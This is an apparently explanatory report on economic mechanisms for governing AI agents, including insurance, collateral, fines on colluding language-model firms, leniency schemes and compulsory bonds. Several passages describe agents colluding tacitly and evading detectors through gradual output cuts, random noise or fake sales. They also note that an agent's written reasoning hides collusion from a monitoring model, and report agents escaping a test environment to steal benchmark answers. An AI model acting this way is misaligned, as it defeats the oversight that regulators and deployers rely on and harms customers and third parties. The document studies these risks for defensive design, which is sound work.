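Underwriters also face the risk that one poisoned page will trick many agents on the same day. The simulation did not include this risk, because its 5,000 jobs failed independently. In the test of different loadings, the underwriter's largest final surplus was 9,431, enough to cover about 84 average losses without collateral. One attack that emptied a hundred insured jobs could use up most or all of that surplus, depending on how much collateral the providers had posted. Once the underwriter ran out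 of money, the remaining customers would bear their own losses.

### Customers who make agents lose

Griefing means making someone else lose money at some cost to oneself and with no direct gain. A rival could pose as a customer to tie up a provider's capital. Suppose the rival agrees to a job with a $20 fee and a $200 premium, waits for the provider to lock up $1,000 of collateral, and then never approves the release of the principal. At 1 per cent a month, a month's delay costs the provider $10 but costs the rival only $2.20 if the agreement refunds the premium. A non-refundable premium would make the rival lose far more than the provider, but it would also charge honest customers whose jobs fell through. Short deadlines limit the harm at less cost.

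False ratings may do more damage. In the numerical model of Gatta and colleagues, business is proportional to the square root of the agent's score, so an agent whose score falls from 1 to 0.9 loses about 5 per cent of its business. The $1 million agent would lose about $3,000 in fees per period. Depending on how the marketplace weights ratings, the rival may need only a series of purchases costing a few cents each. Giving more weight to customers who paid more makes this attack more expensive. It does less to stop an agent from inflating its own score, because someone who owns both the buyer and the seller gets most of the money back.

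False claims for compensation differ from griefing because the customer hopes to profit. The Agentic Risk Standard requires a claimant to state what went wrong, how much he lost and what evidence he has. Unlike Recourse, the protocol in the database example, it doesn't require him to post a bond. If the evaluator believes a false claim, the provider loses its fee and collateral, and the underwriter pays any remainder. Honest customers may then pay higher premiums.

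### Agents and their checkers

If a provider controls the evaluator, a false "pass" leaves the customer with the entire loss. It releases the fee and unlocks the collateral. It also blocks the insurance claim, because the underwriter pays only after the evaluator has found a covered failure. If the evaluator colludes with the customer instead, the provider and underwriter lose. The simulation by Hua and colleagues excludes both possibilities by assuming that everyone learns the true outcome.

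Using several checkers helps only if they are independent. *AgentCity* has three agents repeat a valuable task and accepts the result if two agree. It assumes that each agent has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude and that an honest checker notices a subtle manipulation half the time. Its formula counts the fraud as detected if a single honest checker notices, as long as honest checkers are in the majority. But under a two-of-three rule a single objector is outvoted, so the last column shows the chance of detection if two checkers have to notice.

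| Colluding checkers | Chance of this happening | Detection in *AgentCity*'s formula | Detection if two must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 87.5% | 50% |
| One | 27.9% | 75% | 25% |
| Two or three | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 80.5% | 41% |

On the stricter reading, the stake for a $100,000 project rises from about $376,000 to about $740,000. If two of the three checkers collude, no stake is large enough to deter fraud, because the system never detects it.

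Three honest checkers may still overlook the same manipulation if they all use the same language model. *AgentCity* calculates that perfect correlation between checkers would reduce the detection rate from 80.5 to 48 per cent and raise the necessary stake to $631,000, even with its more generous formula. Five checkers would raise the detection rate to 93.4 per cent if they were independent, but repeating the work would cost 1.67 times as much.

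The 12 per cent figure is an assumption, and cheap identities could make it far too low. Suppose 100 honest agents are available as checkers and an attacker registers another 100, which takes $250 in refundable deposits at the prototype's prices. If the system picks three checkers at random, the attacker has an even chance of controlling at least two. Tying each agent to a human owner would prevent this, provided the registrar confirms that the owners are different people. *AgentCity* assumes that the registrar, itself an agent, is trustworthy.

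Human judges can also take bribes. *AgentCity* proposes a panel of seven, each of whom would deposit a seventh of the project's value, with five votes deciding a case. An attacker who compensated five members for their deposits would pay 71 per cent of the project's value. *AgentCity* calls bribery at such prices economically irrational, but its stake calculation assumes that a cheat can take the project's whole value, which would leave the attacker a profit of 29 per cent of that value.

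### Terms that leave something out

A signed hash proves which terms the parties accepted, but not that the terms were adequate. Andy's request specifies the amount, the source account, the currencies and the deadline, but not an exchange rate. A provider could convert the $10 at a rate 20 per cent worse than the market's, submit a genuine receipt and still meet every stated term. Andy would lose $2 and have no valid claim.

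He could require a rate within 1 per cent of a published benchmark, but he would then have to name the benchmark, specify when it applies, and decide what happens if the price feed fails. A bank or an experienced trader would know to ask for all this, but an assistant that drafts a new agreement for each job may not, and the provider has no reason to point out the omission.

Such terms are harder to write for a market report. A program can check the report's length, delivery date and number of sources, but a useless report can pass all those checks, and the customer then bears the loss. If the agreement requires only that the report be "useful", the evaluator decides what that means, and a provider that worked in good faith may go unpaid.

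Some harms have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues mention defamation, breaches of privacy, biased output and psychological harm, but leave open how to measure them for a contract. Until the parties agree on an amount or a way to calculate one, a policy with fixed payouts can't cover these harms. Without that cover, the injured person has to rely on the law, and the provider may get its collateral back before a court hears the case.

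## An experiment with fines: language-model firms that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties change the behaviour of real language models, which the simulation of the Agentic Risk Standard could not show. They put models in charge of competing firms and had a program fine firms that seemed to be dividing the market between them. They compared the fines with a written prohibition and with no rule. The fines came out of profits instead of a deposit, but the experiment is some of the most direct evidence on whether language-model agents respond to automatic penalties.

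### How firms collude without talking

Each of two firms decides every round how much to make of two products, A and B. Neither firm sets a price. The price of each product depends on *Q*, the amount that the two firms make of it together:

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2.

Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while Firm 2's costs are reversed. In Cournot competition, firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

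In the competitive benchmark, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given the other's output. Each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round.

The firms can earn more if each leaves one product to the other. Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, Firm 2 does the reverse, both prices rise to $70, and each firm earns $1,800. They can reach this arrangement without communicating, but each has a short-term incentive to break it. If Firm 2 added 20 units of A, it would earn an extra $200 that round and cost Firm 1 $600. Firm 2 has a reason to hold back only if it expects Firm 1 to retaliate, since a return to competition would cost each firm $356 in every later round.

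The experiment replicates a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which language models with these cost differences divided the market in all ten reported runs without being told to.

### From a warning to a suspension

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three configurations paired a model with itself, and three paired two different models. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. Each model had instructions to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The models received up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes for themselves, but could not send messages to each other.

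One regime had no rule against collusion. In another, every prompt included a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. The notice mentioned possible monitoring but set no penalty.

Under the regime with sanctions, a detector checked the public record of the market each round. It was an ordinary program, with no language model in it, and it looked for four signals:

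- synchronised moves, when the firms change their output in the same direction by at least a set percentage;
- a lack of variation, when the firms' quantities of a product stay close together for several rounds;
- concentration, when one firm makes most of a product;
- specialisation, when a firm makes mostly one product.

A firm that set off the detector first received a public warning. If the signals continued, the program took 35 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent for repeated violations, with a minimum fine of $200. The last step was suspension, typically for five rounds, during which the firm could not produce. The program could apply only the sanctions listed in a public file, and it recorded each one in a permanent log.

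Firms could also regain good standing. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined firm could return after enough clean rounds. It could also earn a credit with two consecutive rounds of recovery and use it to lower its fine by one level. It could hold at most three credits, which lost their value over ten rounds. A firm got no relief while the market stayed too concentrated. These routes back affect incentives because a firm that would lose all its profit either way would have no reason to stop colluding.

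### What changed under sanctions

Each run received a grade from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive benchmark. Under the benchmark, a firm devotes 64 per cent of its output to its cheaper product. If the two firms mirror each other, a run reaches tier 4 when that share passes 84 per cent.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
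|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 1, mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2, moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3, strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4, severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If the sanctions had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32. However, the six results are not fully independent, because they come from three models in different combinations.

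The written prohibition lowered Grok-4 Fast's mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. The comparison between the prohibition and the sanctions is somewhat uneven. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the fines and credits and dropped those that failed to reduce severe market division, but they describe no similar search for a prohibition that worked. They did collect new data for the final test.

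### Does a lower tier mean lower prices?

Two of the detector's four signals, concentration and specialisation, also determine the tier. A firm that learns to avoid the detector will therefore tend to get a better grade, whether or not its customers benefit. The game's price formula shows how far the grade and the price can diverge. The table assumes that both firms make the same choices about their cheaper and more expensive products.

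| | Cheaper product | Other product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Complete division | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Division with high output | 80 | 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| Benchmark mix, lower output | 38 | 22 | $70.00 | $1,580 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues found that their models often settled near the 80 and 5 in the third row. That outcome would count as severe collusion in the experiment, although customers pay less than under competition and the firms gain nothing. In the last row, the firms charge as much as if they had divided the market completely, but the grade is "no evidence". Firms could also escape the detector by cutting output gradually and at different times. Nothing indicates that the sanctioned models did this, but the tiers would not reveal it if they had.

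The results include no prices, and the profit figures don't settle the question. The two firms together earned $79,829 per run without a rule and $66,815 under sanctions, but the fines may explain part of the difference. The paper also gives a "profit excess" of 26.63 for firms without a rule. That number matches the profit from a whole run divided by the benchmark for a single round ($2,889 for both firms combined), minus one, so it doesn't show that the firms earned more than competitors would. Their average profit per round exceeded the benchmark only if the runs were shorter than 28 rounds, and at least one run lasted 25.

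The models may have specialised for an innocent reason, since each firm can make one product for $10 less. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by enforcement, so it tests whether agents punish a partner that breaks the arrangement instead of looking only at outcomes. However, apparent punishment may not show deterrence. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied pricing agents trained by Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They matched agents from separate training runs and concluded that the apparent punishment did not establish deterrence, because it depended on which pair had trained together.

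### Was it the fine or the message?

Sanctioned firms received a new notice before every decision. It listed the conduct under review, the firm's status, its fines and its rival's status. It also advised the firm to diversify and avoid lasting specialisation. A firm that followed this advice would get a lower tier even if the fines did not affect its decisions. The written prohibition also banned specialisation, but it gave no feedback and was the same in every round.

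One published notice shows that a firm could still receive warnings and advice in rounds when it was not fined. In round 25 of one run, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini still had the status "penalised", with a penalty rate of 100 per cent. But its most recent fine, of $1,442, dated from round 11, so it had gone 13 rounds without a fine. If the 100 per cent rate already applied in round 11, the firm's profit that round was almost exactly the competitive level, and the fine took ordinary earnings rather than a gain from collusion.

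Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups: firms that read the notices but never pay, and firms that pay but receive no advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied features such as the prominence of the fines while choosing their settings, but their main results compare only the complete regimes. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses a suitable method. It saves the history of a group that already colludes and restarts the group from that point several times with different interventions, so differences in how the collusion began can't explain the results. Established collusion would also be a harder test for sanctions, which took effect around the fifth round on average in *Institutional AI*.

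### Correction after the event

The firms knew about the penalties from the start, but the program still acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat alone rarely kept them from triggering the detector. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests for a suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row. The record of warnings and fines suggests that many firms changed course after receiving one.

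That is still a response to penalties, but it comes after some of the harm has been done. A few rounds of high prices may be tolerable, but an agent can delete a database with a single mistake. Some of the sanctions may also have been false alarms. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, but they do not report how often they occurred.

The fines were large enough to meet the deterrence condition if the detector was reliable. Complete division earns a firm $356 a round more than competition, and a fine of 35 per cent takes $630 of its $1,800. This fine removes the gain if the program imposes it in at least 56 per cent of the rounds in which the firm colludes. A 75 per cent fine would be enough if imposed in 26 per cent of those rounds, and a 100 per cent fine in 20 per cent.

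The free warning leaves a loophole, however. One published warning took effect by round 5 and lasted until round 11. Two firms could divide the market for four rounds, receive a warning, compete for six rounds until it expires and then start again. Each would gain an average of $142 a round and never pay a fine. *Institutional AI* lists such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that later tests should look for. Penalizing the first offence would close this loophole, but it would also make every false alarm more expensive.

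The firms in the experiment also could not leave the market. A real agent could divide a market for four rounds, keep the extra $1,422 and leave before the first fine, unless it would lose a deposit of at least that amount.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a framework that they had developed themselves. They acknowledge that a market with two firms, no contracts and no new entrants is a narrow case, and that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. They call for tests with three or more firms and open communication. No exact replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other researchers have tried similar penalties in different markets.

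### Fines in other simulated markets

A 2026 position paper, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, found that fines had little effect. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model acted as firms and set prices, while a third copy acted as a "warden" that could fine them. Without fines, the firms earned 44 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought them. With fines, they earned 39 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

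But the fines came to only a few per cent of profits, while a return to competition would have cost the firms about 18 per cent. A firm maximising its profits would therefore have paid the fines and kept dividing the market, so the result doesn't contradict *Institutional AI*, where the fines were at least 35 per cent. The two experiments also differ in the models, the kind of market and who set the fines, so the size of the fines may not fully explain the different results.

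Instructions to that model sometimes backfired. With a prompt to avoid collusion and penalties, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.96, above the monopoly price of $1.93. Profits fell, but not because the model had become more competitive. GPT-5.4 responded better to such prompts.

Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compared three remedies in a similar pricing game with DeepSeek-V3.1. When the prompt emphasised protecting profits and there was no remedy, 76 per cent of runs ended with prices above the competitive level. A written warning reduced the overpricing but did not end it. Deducting expected damages from the firms' payoffs brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a competitor that set random prices lowered them further. Garra describes this evidence as preliminary.

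The damages follow a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually charges, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The fines in *Institutional AI* lack this effect because the output that maximises profit also maximises what remains after a 35 per cent deduction. A firm that expects to be fined therefore gains from colluding less only if that brings it below the detector's thresholds.

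Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, adapted the detector and the ladder to a barter market. Eighteen agents each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. Either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. During the 200 rounds, the experimenters added 16 "trolls", simple programs that always cheated. The table gives the total benefit per honest agent under some of the eight arrangements.

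| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Detector, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 189 | 685 |

Fines made no difference before the trolls arrived and helped a little afterwards. No fine can deter a program that always cheats, so the benefit may have come from suspensions that kept trolls out of the market. The mediator worked better because neither side could cheat once both had accepted it, as when an escrow service holds both halves of an exchange. Signatories breached 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due, despite a penalty worth twice the value of a traded unit, though the trolls may account for some of those breaches. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so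 chance could explain the smaller differences.

### When agents have to punish one another

Making punishment voluntary and expensive produced the worst result in that market. Each agent preferred to let others pay to punish. Economists study this problem with public-goods games, in which every player benefits from a common fund but gains more by letting others contribute.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which each of seven agents received 20 tokens a round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally. If everybody contributed everything, each earned 12 tokens more than if nobody did. But with all seven in one group, an agent that kept its 20 tokens gained about 15 at the others' expense. Before contributing, agents could join a group that let members reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment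 took three from the target, so one token from each of the other six would have more than cancelled the gain from free-riding.

| | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
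| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did while hardly punishing anyone, so punishments themselves can't explain its cooperation. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and used them more, but its contributions stayed close to half of its tokens. The models that reason at length before answering generally contributed less, and some of them wrote that keeping their tokens was the best strategy. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Because the agents chose their own groups, the game also can't show how the same agent would have behaved without sanctions.

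*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage, which raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, slightly lowered those of language models of every size. The agents tended to punish those who contributed more, so nobody had a reason to be generous. The failure may therefore lie in how the agents punished rather than in how they responded to punishment. A program that fines the right party, as the one in *Institutional AI* was meant to do, avoids both the misdirected punishment and the cost to the punisher.

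### Penalties that change the training

The language models in these experiments could adapt only by reading about earlier rounds, but a penalty can also shape an agent during training. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The learners could sign binding contracts that transferred reward from one to another.

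Suppose a factory gains 100 by polluting a river, which costs a fishery 150. Both are better off if the fishery contracts to pay the factory 120 for keeping the water clean. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium in which no agent would want to change its plan at any stage gives the best outcome for the group. Agents found this behaviour harder to learn than the theorem suggests, so the researchers devised a training method to help them find good contracts.

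*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a survey by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), describes an experiment in which Chica and colleagues trained competing platforms with Q-learning and fined any platform that charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the fine rose. The rule discourages a platform from raising its price first, but it would not penalise platforms that already charged the same high price.

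Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training language models on their profit after sanctions. This would reward a firm for competing, but also for cutting output without changing its mix of products. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might add random variation to hide their coordination or rotate between several collusive patterns. They recommend random audits, so that agents can't predict when they will be checked. Such audits would be especially useful with a public rulebook like the one in *Institutional AI*, because anyone can read the thresholds in it.

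An agent's written reasoning may not show an auditor whether it is colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* describes an experiment in which a model's internal activity was altered to make it more or less collusive. The share of extra monopoly profit ranged from 1 to 78 per cent, but another model's estimate of the chance of collusion, based on the written reasoning, stayed between 32 and 34 per cent.

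### Immunity for the first to confess

Competition authorities can turn the members of a cartel against one another as an alternative to better detectors. Leniency programmes offer immunity or a large reduction in fines to the first member that reports the others. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other firms paid €2.93 billion.

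The offer works because an agent that stays silent risks being reported by the other. Suppose two colluding agents each face a fine of 1,000 if anybody exposes them. If both stay silent, each has an expected loss of 200 from ordinary detection and an expected gain of 300 from further collusion, for a net gain of 100. An agent that reports alone loses nothing. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected loss is 500. An agent therefore does better to report if it estimates the probability that the other will report at more than one in six.

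This reasoning assumes that the agents choose separately. If they are copies of one model and always make the same choice, neither can report alone. They lose 500 if they report and gain 100 if they stay silent, so both do better by staying silent. Leniency may therefore be weakest where many deployers use the same model.

A marketplace could also protect the first agent to compete. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee in which a platform guarantees the revenue of the first firm to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, firms then race to cut prices and the platform never has to pay. But agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, or refuse to deal with an agent that has reported before.

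Agents may also have nothing to confess. The firms in *Institutional AI* made no agreement, and the detector already had data on every quantity they produced. A report would be more useful against agents that exchange hidden messages, because a participant could reveal the code. But a model can fall into a collusive pattern without representing it as collusion, and Idowu and colleagues point out that a model's report may be hard to check.

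Deposits could discourage false reports of collusion. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme for embodied agents, such as robots, in which an informant sends encrypted evidence and a deposit from an anonymous address. The system's manager then watches whether the accused agents behave as the report predicted, and the informant loses its deposit if they don't. An honest informant could also lose its deposit if the accused agents became suspicious and changed their plans. The colluding agents have deposits at risk too, and *Sticky Collusion* cites a finding that embodied agents colluded less when they forfeited such deposits if caught.

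## Proposals to require a bond before an AI agent may operate

Most of the deposits described so far are voluntary. Eric Alston, a legal scholar at the University of Wyoming who co-wrote the survey of validator penalties, proposes making deposits compulsory for AI agents. His paper, *Whom Do You Sue? Bonded Penalties for AI Agents Beyond the Reach of Civil Liability*, appeared in September 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), describes the harms he has in mind, five requirements for a scheme, and his reasons for not naming an amount.

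### Harm without a defendant

A victim who wins in court can collect damages only from a defendant whom the court can identify and who can pay. Alston argues that a growing class of agents will leave victims without such a defendant. The deployer may be pseudonymous, insolvent or in a country beyond the court's reach. In other cases, many agents may cause harm together even though each one's conduct was harmless by itself.

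Automated trading illustrates how harm can arise when programs interact. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite research on the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which about $1 trillion of market value disappeared within 15 minutes. Trading programs probably made the fall worse, but an investor who lost money would have struggled to identify one program whose sales had caused the loss.

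Alston expects bonds to be most effective for collecting payment where both problems occur together. He also prefers them to ordinary liability for a wider group that includes deployers with little capital and agents that pose as people. He argues that bonds deter this group better because they impose the loss at once, under a mechanical rule, and take resources that the agent itself controls.

That last claim depends on the agent's goal. A year earlier, Alston and colleagues had doubted that an agent would care about a penalty in itself, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents. The experiment with fines suggests that some language models do respond to them, at least when instructed to maximise profit. Pearson and a co-author point out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026) that an agent that can edit its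 own instructions might also tell itself to ignore fines. They think few agents could afford this for long, because even one that only wanted to read Proust all day would have to pay for computing time.

### Five requirements

Suppose a stock exchange admits AI agents. Each agent must present a digital certificate, called a credential, whenever it connects, and the exchange issues one only after the deployer deposits $5,000. Alston's five requirements would then work as follows.

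| Requirement | On the exchange | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent with a credential has a bond | No agent trades until the exchange has its $5,000 | The riskiest agents opt out |
| The venue holds the money, and claims on it have priority | The deployer's other creditors have to wait | The deployer spends it or goes bankrupt |
| Defined triggers cause automatic forfeiture | Software takes money from an agent that sells too fast in a falling market | Victims wait for a court |
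| Exclusion applies to the same credential | The exchange cancels the certificate | The agent pays and carries on |
| The bond covers diffuse harm to third parties | Investors who never dealt with the agent can receive compensation | Only the exchange and its customers have protection |

Victims can recover much more if they have first claim on the bond when a deployer goes bankrupt. Suppose a deployer has $100,000 in assets, including the bond, and owes $1 million, including $5,000 to a victim. If all creditors share in proportion to what they are owed, the victim gets $500. With first claim on a bond of at least $5,000, the victim gets the full $5,000.

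Alston writes that each requirement has a precedent but that no existing proposal for AI agents combines all five. The requirement to cover diffuse harm is probably the hardest to design. If 1,000 agents sell at once and cost other investors $2 million, the exchange could take $2,000 from each bond. That would compensate the investors, but it would give no agent a reason to sell less, because each would pay the same whatever it did.

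The exchange could instead charge each deployer in proportion to its agent's sales. A deployer whose agent had sold half as much would then save about $1,000. If losses grow in proportion to total sales, this equals the harm the agent would have prevented. But in a crash one sale can set off others. If losses grew with the square of total sales, selling half as much would prevent about $2,000 of harm but still save the deployer only $1,000. The exchange would need a higher charge to deter enough selling, and would then collect more than the investors had lost.

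### How card processors use reserves

Alston cites slashing on blockchain networks and "high-volume commercial venues running reserve-and-threshold regimes" as precedents for his scheme. The abstract does not name the venues, but card payments are a familiar example of such a regime.

If a customer disputes a card payment, the company that processed it may have to return the money even if the merchant has disappeared. Processors therefore often hold back part of a risky merchant's income as a rolling reserve. Suppose a merchant sells $100,000 of goods a month and the processor keeps 10 per cent of each payment for six months. The reserve reaches $60,000 after six months and then stays there, because the processor releases the oldest deductions as it takes new ones. If disputes exceed a set share of payments, the processor can demand a larger reserve or close the account.

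This arrangement lets a merchant start without capital, which would also suit a new AI agent. But the protection is weakest at the beginning. A fraudulent merchant who takes $100,000 in the first month, ships nothing and disappears leaves only $10,000 behind.

Alston regards his two precedents, card processors' reserves and validator slashing, as field tests under adversarial, pseudonymous and machine-speed conditions, but each covers only part of what he proposes. Card processors normally know who their merchants are, and the reserves protect processors and cardholders, not the public at large. Validators can be pseudonymous, but signatures prove their most serious faults, and slashing doesn't compensate users who suffer from an attack. Neither precedent shows whether a program can fairly charge many agents for a loss they caused together.

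### Why Alston does not name an amount

Alston deliberately avoids proposing an optimal bond. An optimising agent, or the process that selects and deploys agents, will take any penalty rule into account. Agents will therefore change their behaviour in response, and he expects them to do so faster and more completely than most people regulators deal with.

An agent can evade a card-style complaint threshold by making fake sales. Suppose a venue penalises any agent with complaints on more than 1 per cent of its sales. An agent with 20 complaints on 1,000 sales has a rate of 2 per cent. If it makes another 1,500 tiny sales to accounts it controls, the rate falls to 0.8 per cent, although the same 20 customers are unhappy. Doubling the bond would make these fake sales more worthwhile. The venue would do better to count complaints by value or ignore sales between related accounts, but agents would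 then look for a way around the new rule.

Alston surveys which triggers resist manipulation, how a venue can keep resources within its reach, and where people still have to use discretion, but he doesn't give a figure. He expects venues to keep different rules and considers this beneficial. A trick that defeats one venue's trigger may fail at another, and varied rules would also avoid the near-uniform 5 per cent penalty that many blockchain networks seem to have copied from one another.

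### When a lawsuit is enough

The case for a bond is much weaker if the deployer is known and can pay. In July 2026, according to LawAI (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pearson and her co-author write that the agents stole the answers to problems on a cybersecurity benchmark, and they call OpenAI a clear target for a lawsuit. The agents all had one deployer, and even 1,000 bonds of $5,000 would have come to only $5 million, probably a small sum for OpenAI. The agents probably would not have had bonds under Alston's scheme anyway, because they were supposed to stay inside a test and nobody would have had a reason to get them credentials for an outside venue.

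Lawyers disagree about how far liability can extend when an agent acts in ways its deployer didn't intend. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper that argues that developers, deployers and users should not escape responsibility just because the system was autonomous. Hadfield and Koh see more difficulty, because few legal rules hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal usually answers only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. If an agent was told only to make $1 million, it is hard to say which acts fall outside that authority.

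Even if courts settled this disagreement in the victims' favour, that would not help a victim whose defendant has no money. If the defendant does have money, a court can examine facts that an automatic trigger does not take into account and award the full loss. Alston's argument allows for this, since he accepts that courts will sometimes find a deployer who ignored warnings or a developer who shipped a defective product.

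The effect of a bond depends on whether it adds to liability or replaces it. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a scheme in which a deployer's bond is destroyed after verified harm. The deployer can lose no more than the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but liability is uncapped outside them. This gives deployers a reason to join the scheme and to keep their agents within those limits.

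The cap also weakens their incentive to take care within those bounds. Suppose a precaution costs $50,000 and cuts the risk of a $10 million loss from 2 per cent to 1. A rich firm with full liability takes the precaution because it saves $100,000 on average. If a $1 million bond caps the firm's liability, the precaution saves it only $10,000, so the firm skips it, as one of Shavell's judgment-proof injurers would.

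Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares three other ways to deal with harm from agents: ordinary liability (the stick), immunity for firms that adopt safety measures (the carrot), and a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly (the net). It calls for research into combining them. The fund could cover diffuse harm, but it would deter carelessness only if riskier deployers had to contribute more.

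### Insurance instead of locked money

The law makes drivers buy insurance because they don't keep enough cash to pay for a serious accident. Pearson and her co-author consider requiring insurance for agents too, perhaps as a condition for buying computing power. Insurance gives victims access to much more money than a bond does for the same annual cost. If tying up money costs 1 per cent a month, a $100,000 bond costs $12,000 a year. If the chance of a full claim is 1 per cent a year and the insurer adds 50 per cent for its costs and profit, the same cover costs $1,500 a year.

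An insured deployer loses nothing directly when its agent causes harm. The insurer can raise the premium after a claim, but only if the agent's claims record stays with it. Pearson and her co-author worry that an agent could abandon its legal identity after a claim and buy new cover with a clean record. It could also learn which harms the policy excludes. Victims of those harms would get nothing, while the agent kept the benefits of having insurance.

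A small bond could restore some of the incentive. If the deployer deposited $5,000 to pay the first part of any claim and insured the other $95,000, the yearly cost in this example would be about $2,025. Victims could still collect $100,000, and the deployer would lose $5,000 when its agent caused a serious loss. The insurer would still have to estimate the risk, which was also the main obstacle to voluntary underwriting.

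### Knowing who is behind an agent

In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) asked whom a customer could sue if an agent sold faulty goods or disappeared with a deposit. A year later, Hadfield and Koh described two possible answers. Governments could require every agent that makes a contract to be registered to a person or company legally accountable for it. Or they could give agents legal personhood, much as they do corporations, and require them to hold assets that a court could seize.

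Such registration is a legal invention, though people take it for granted for themselves and for companies. Hadfield and Koh mention that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames to help collect taxes and conscript soldiers. A modern firm has to register with an American state before it can sue in that state's courts. AI agents have no comparable system yet.

Registration and a bond solve different parts of the problem. If every agent had a verified owner, victims could find somebody to sue, but that owner might be a shell company with no assets. A bond makes money available to victims even if nobody knows who the owner is. The agent doesn't need legal personhood, because a deployer can supply the deposit. But a venue that doesn't know who owns which agents can't easily tell when a hundred bonded credentials belong to one deployer who plans to use them together.

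Whoever keeps a register must also decide how long an offence stays on it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent should be blacklisted for ever after an accidental breach. Records let future partners avoid cheats, but in some economic models people are better off when old records are erased, for instance because customers stop crowding around the few sellers with long histories. Alston's exclusion rule requires the same choice. If a new credential costs only another $5,000, exclusion adds little to the loss of the bond, but a permanent ban on the owner could be far too harsh for one mistake.

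### Bonds for dangerous tasks

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends bonds for a different reason. The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, think that human-level general intelligence may first emerge from many specialised agents working together, so they want to make the market in which agents deal with one another safer, as well as the agents themselves.

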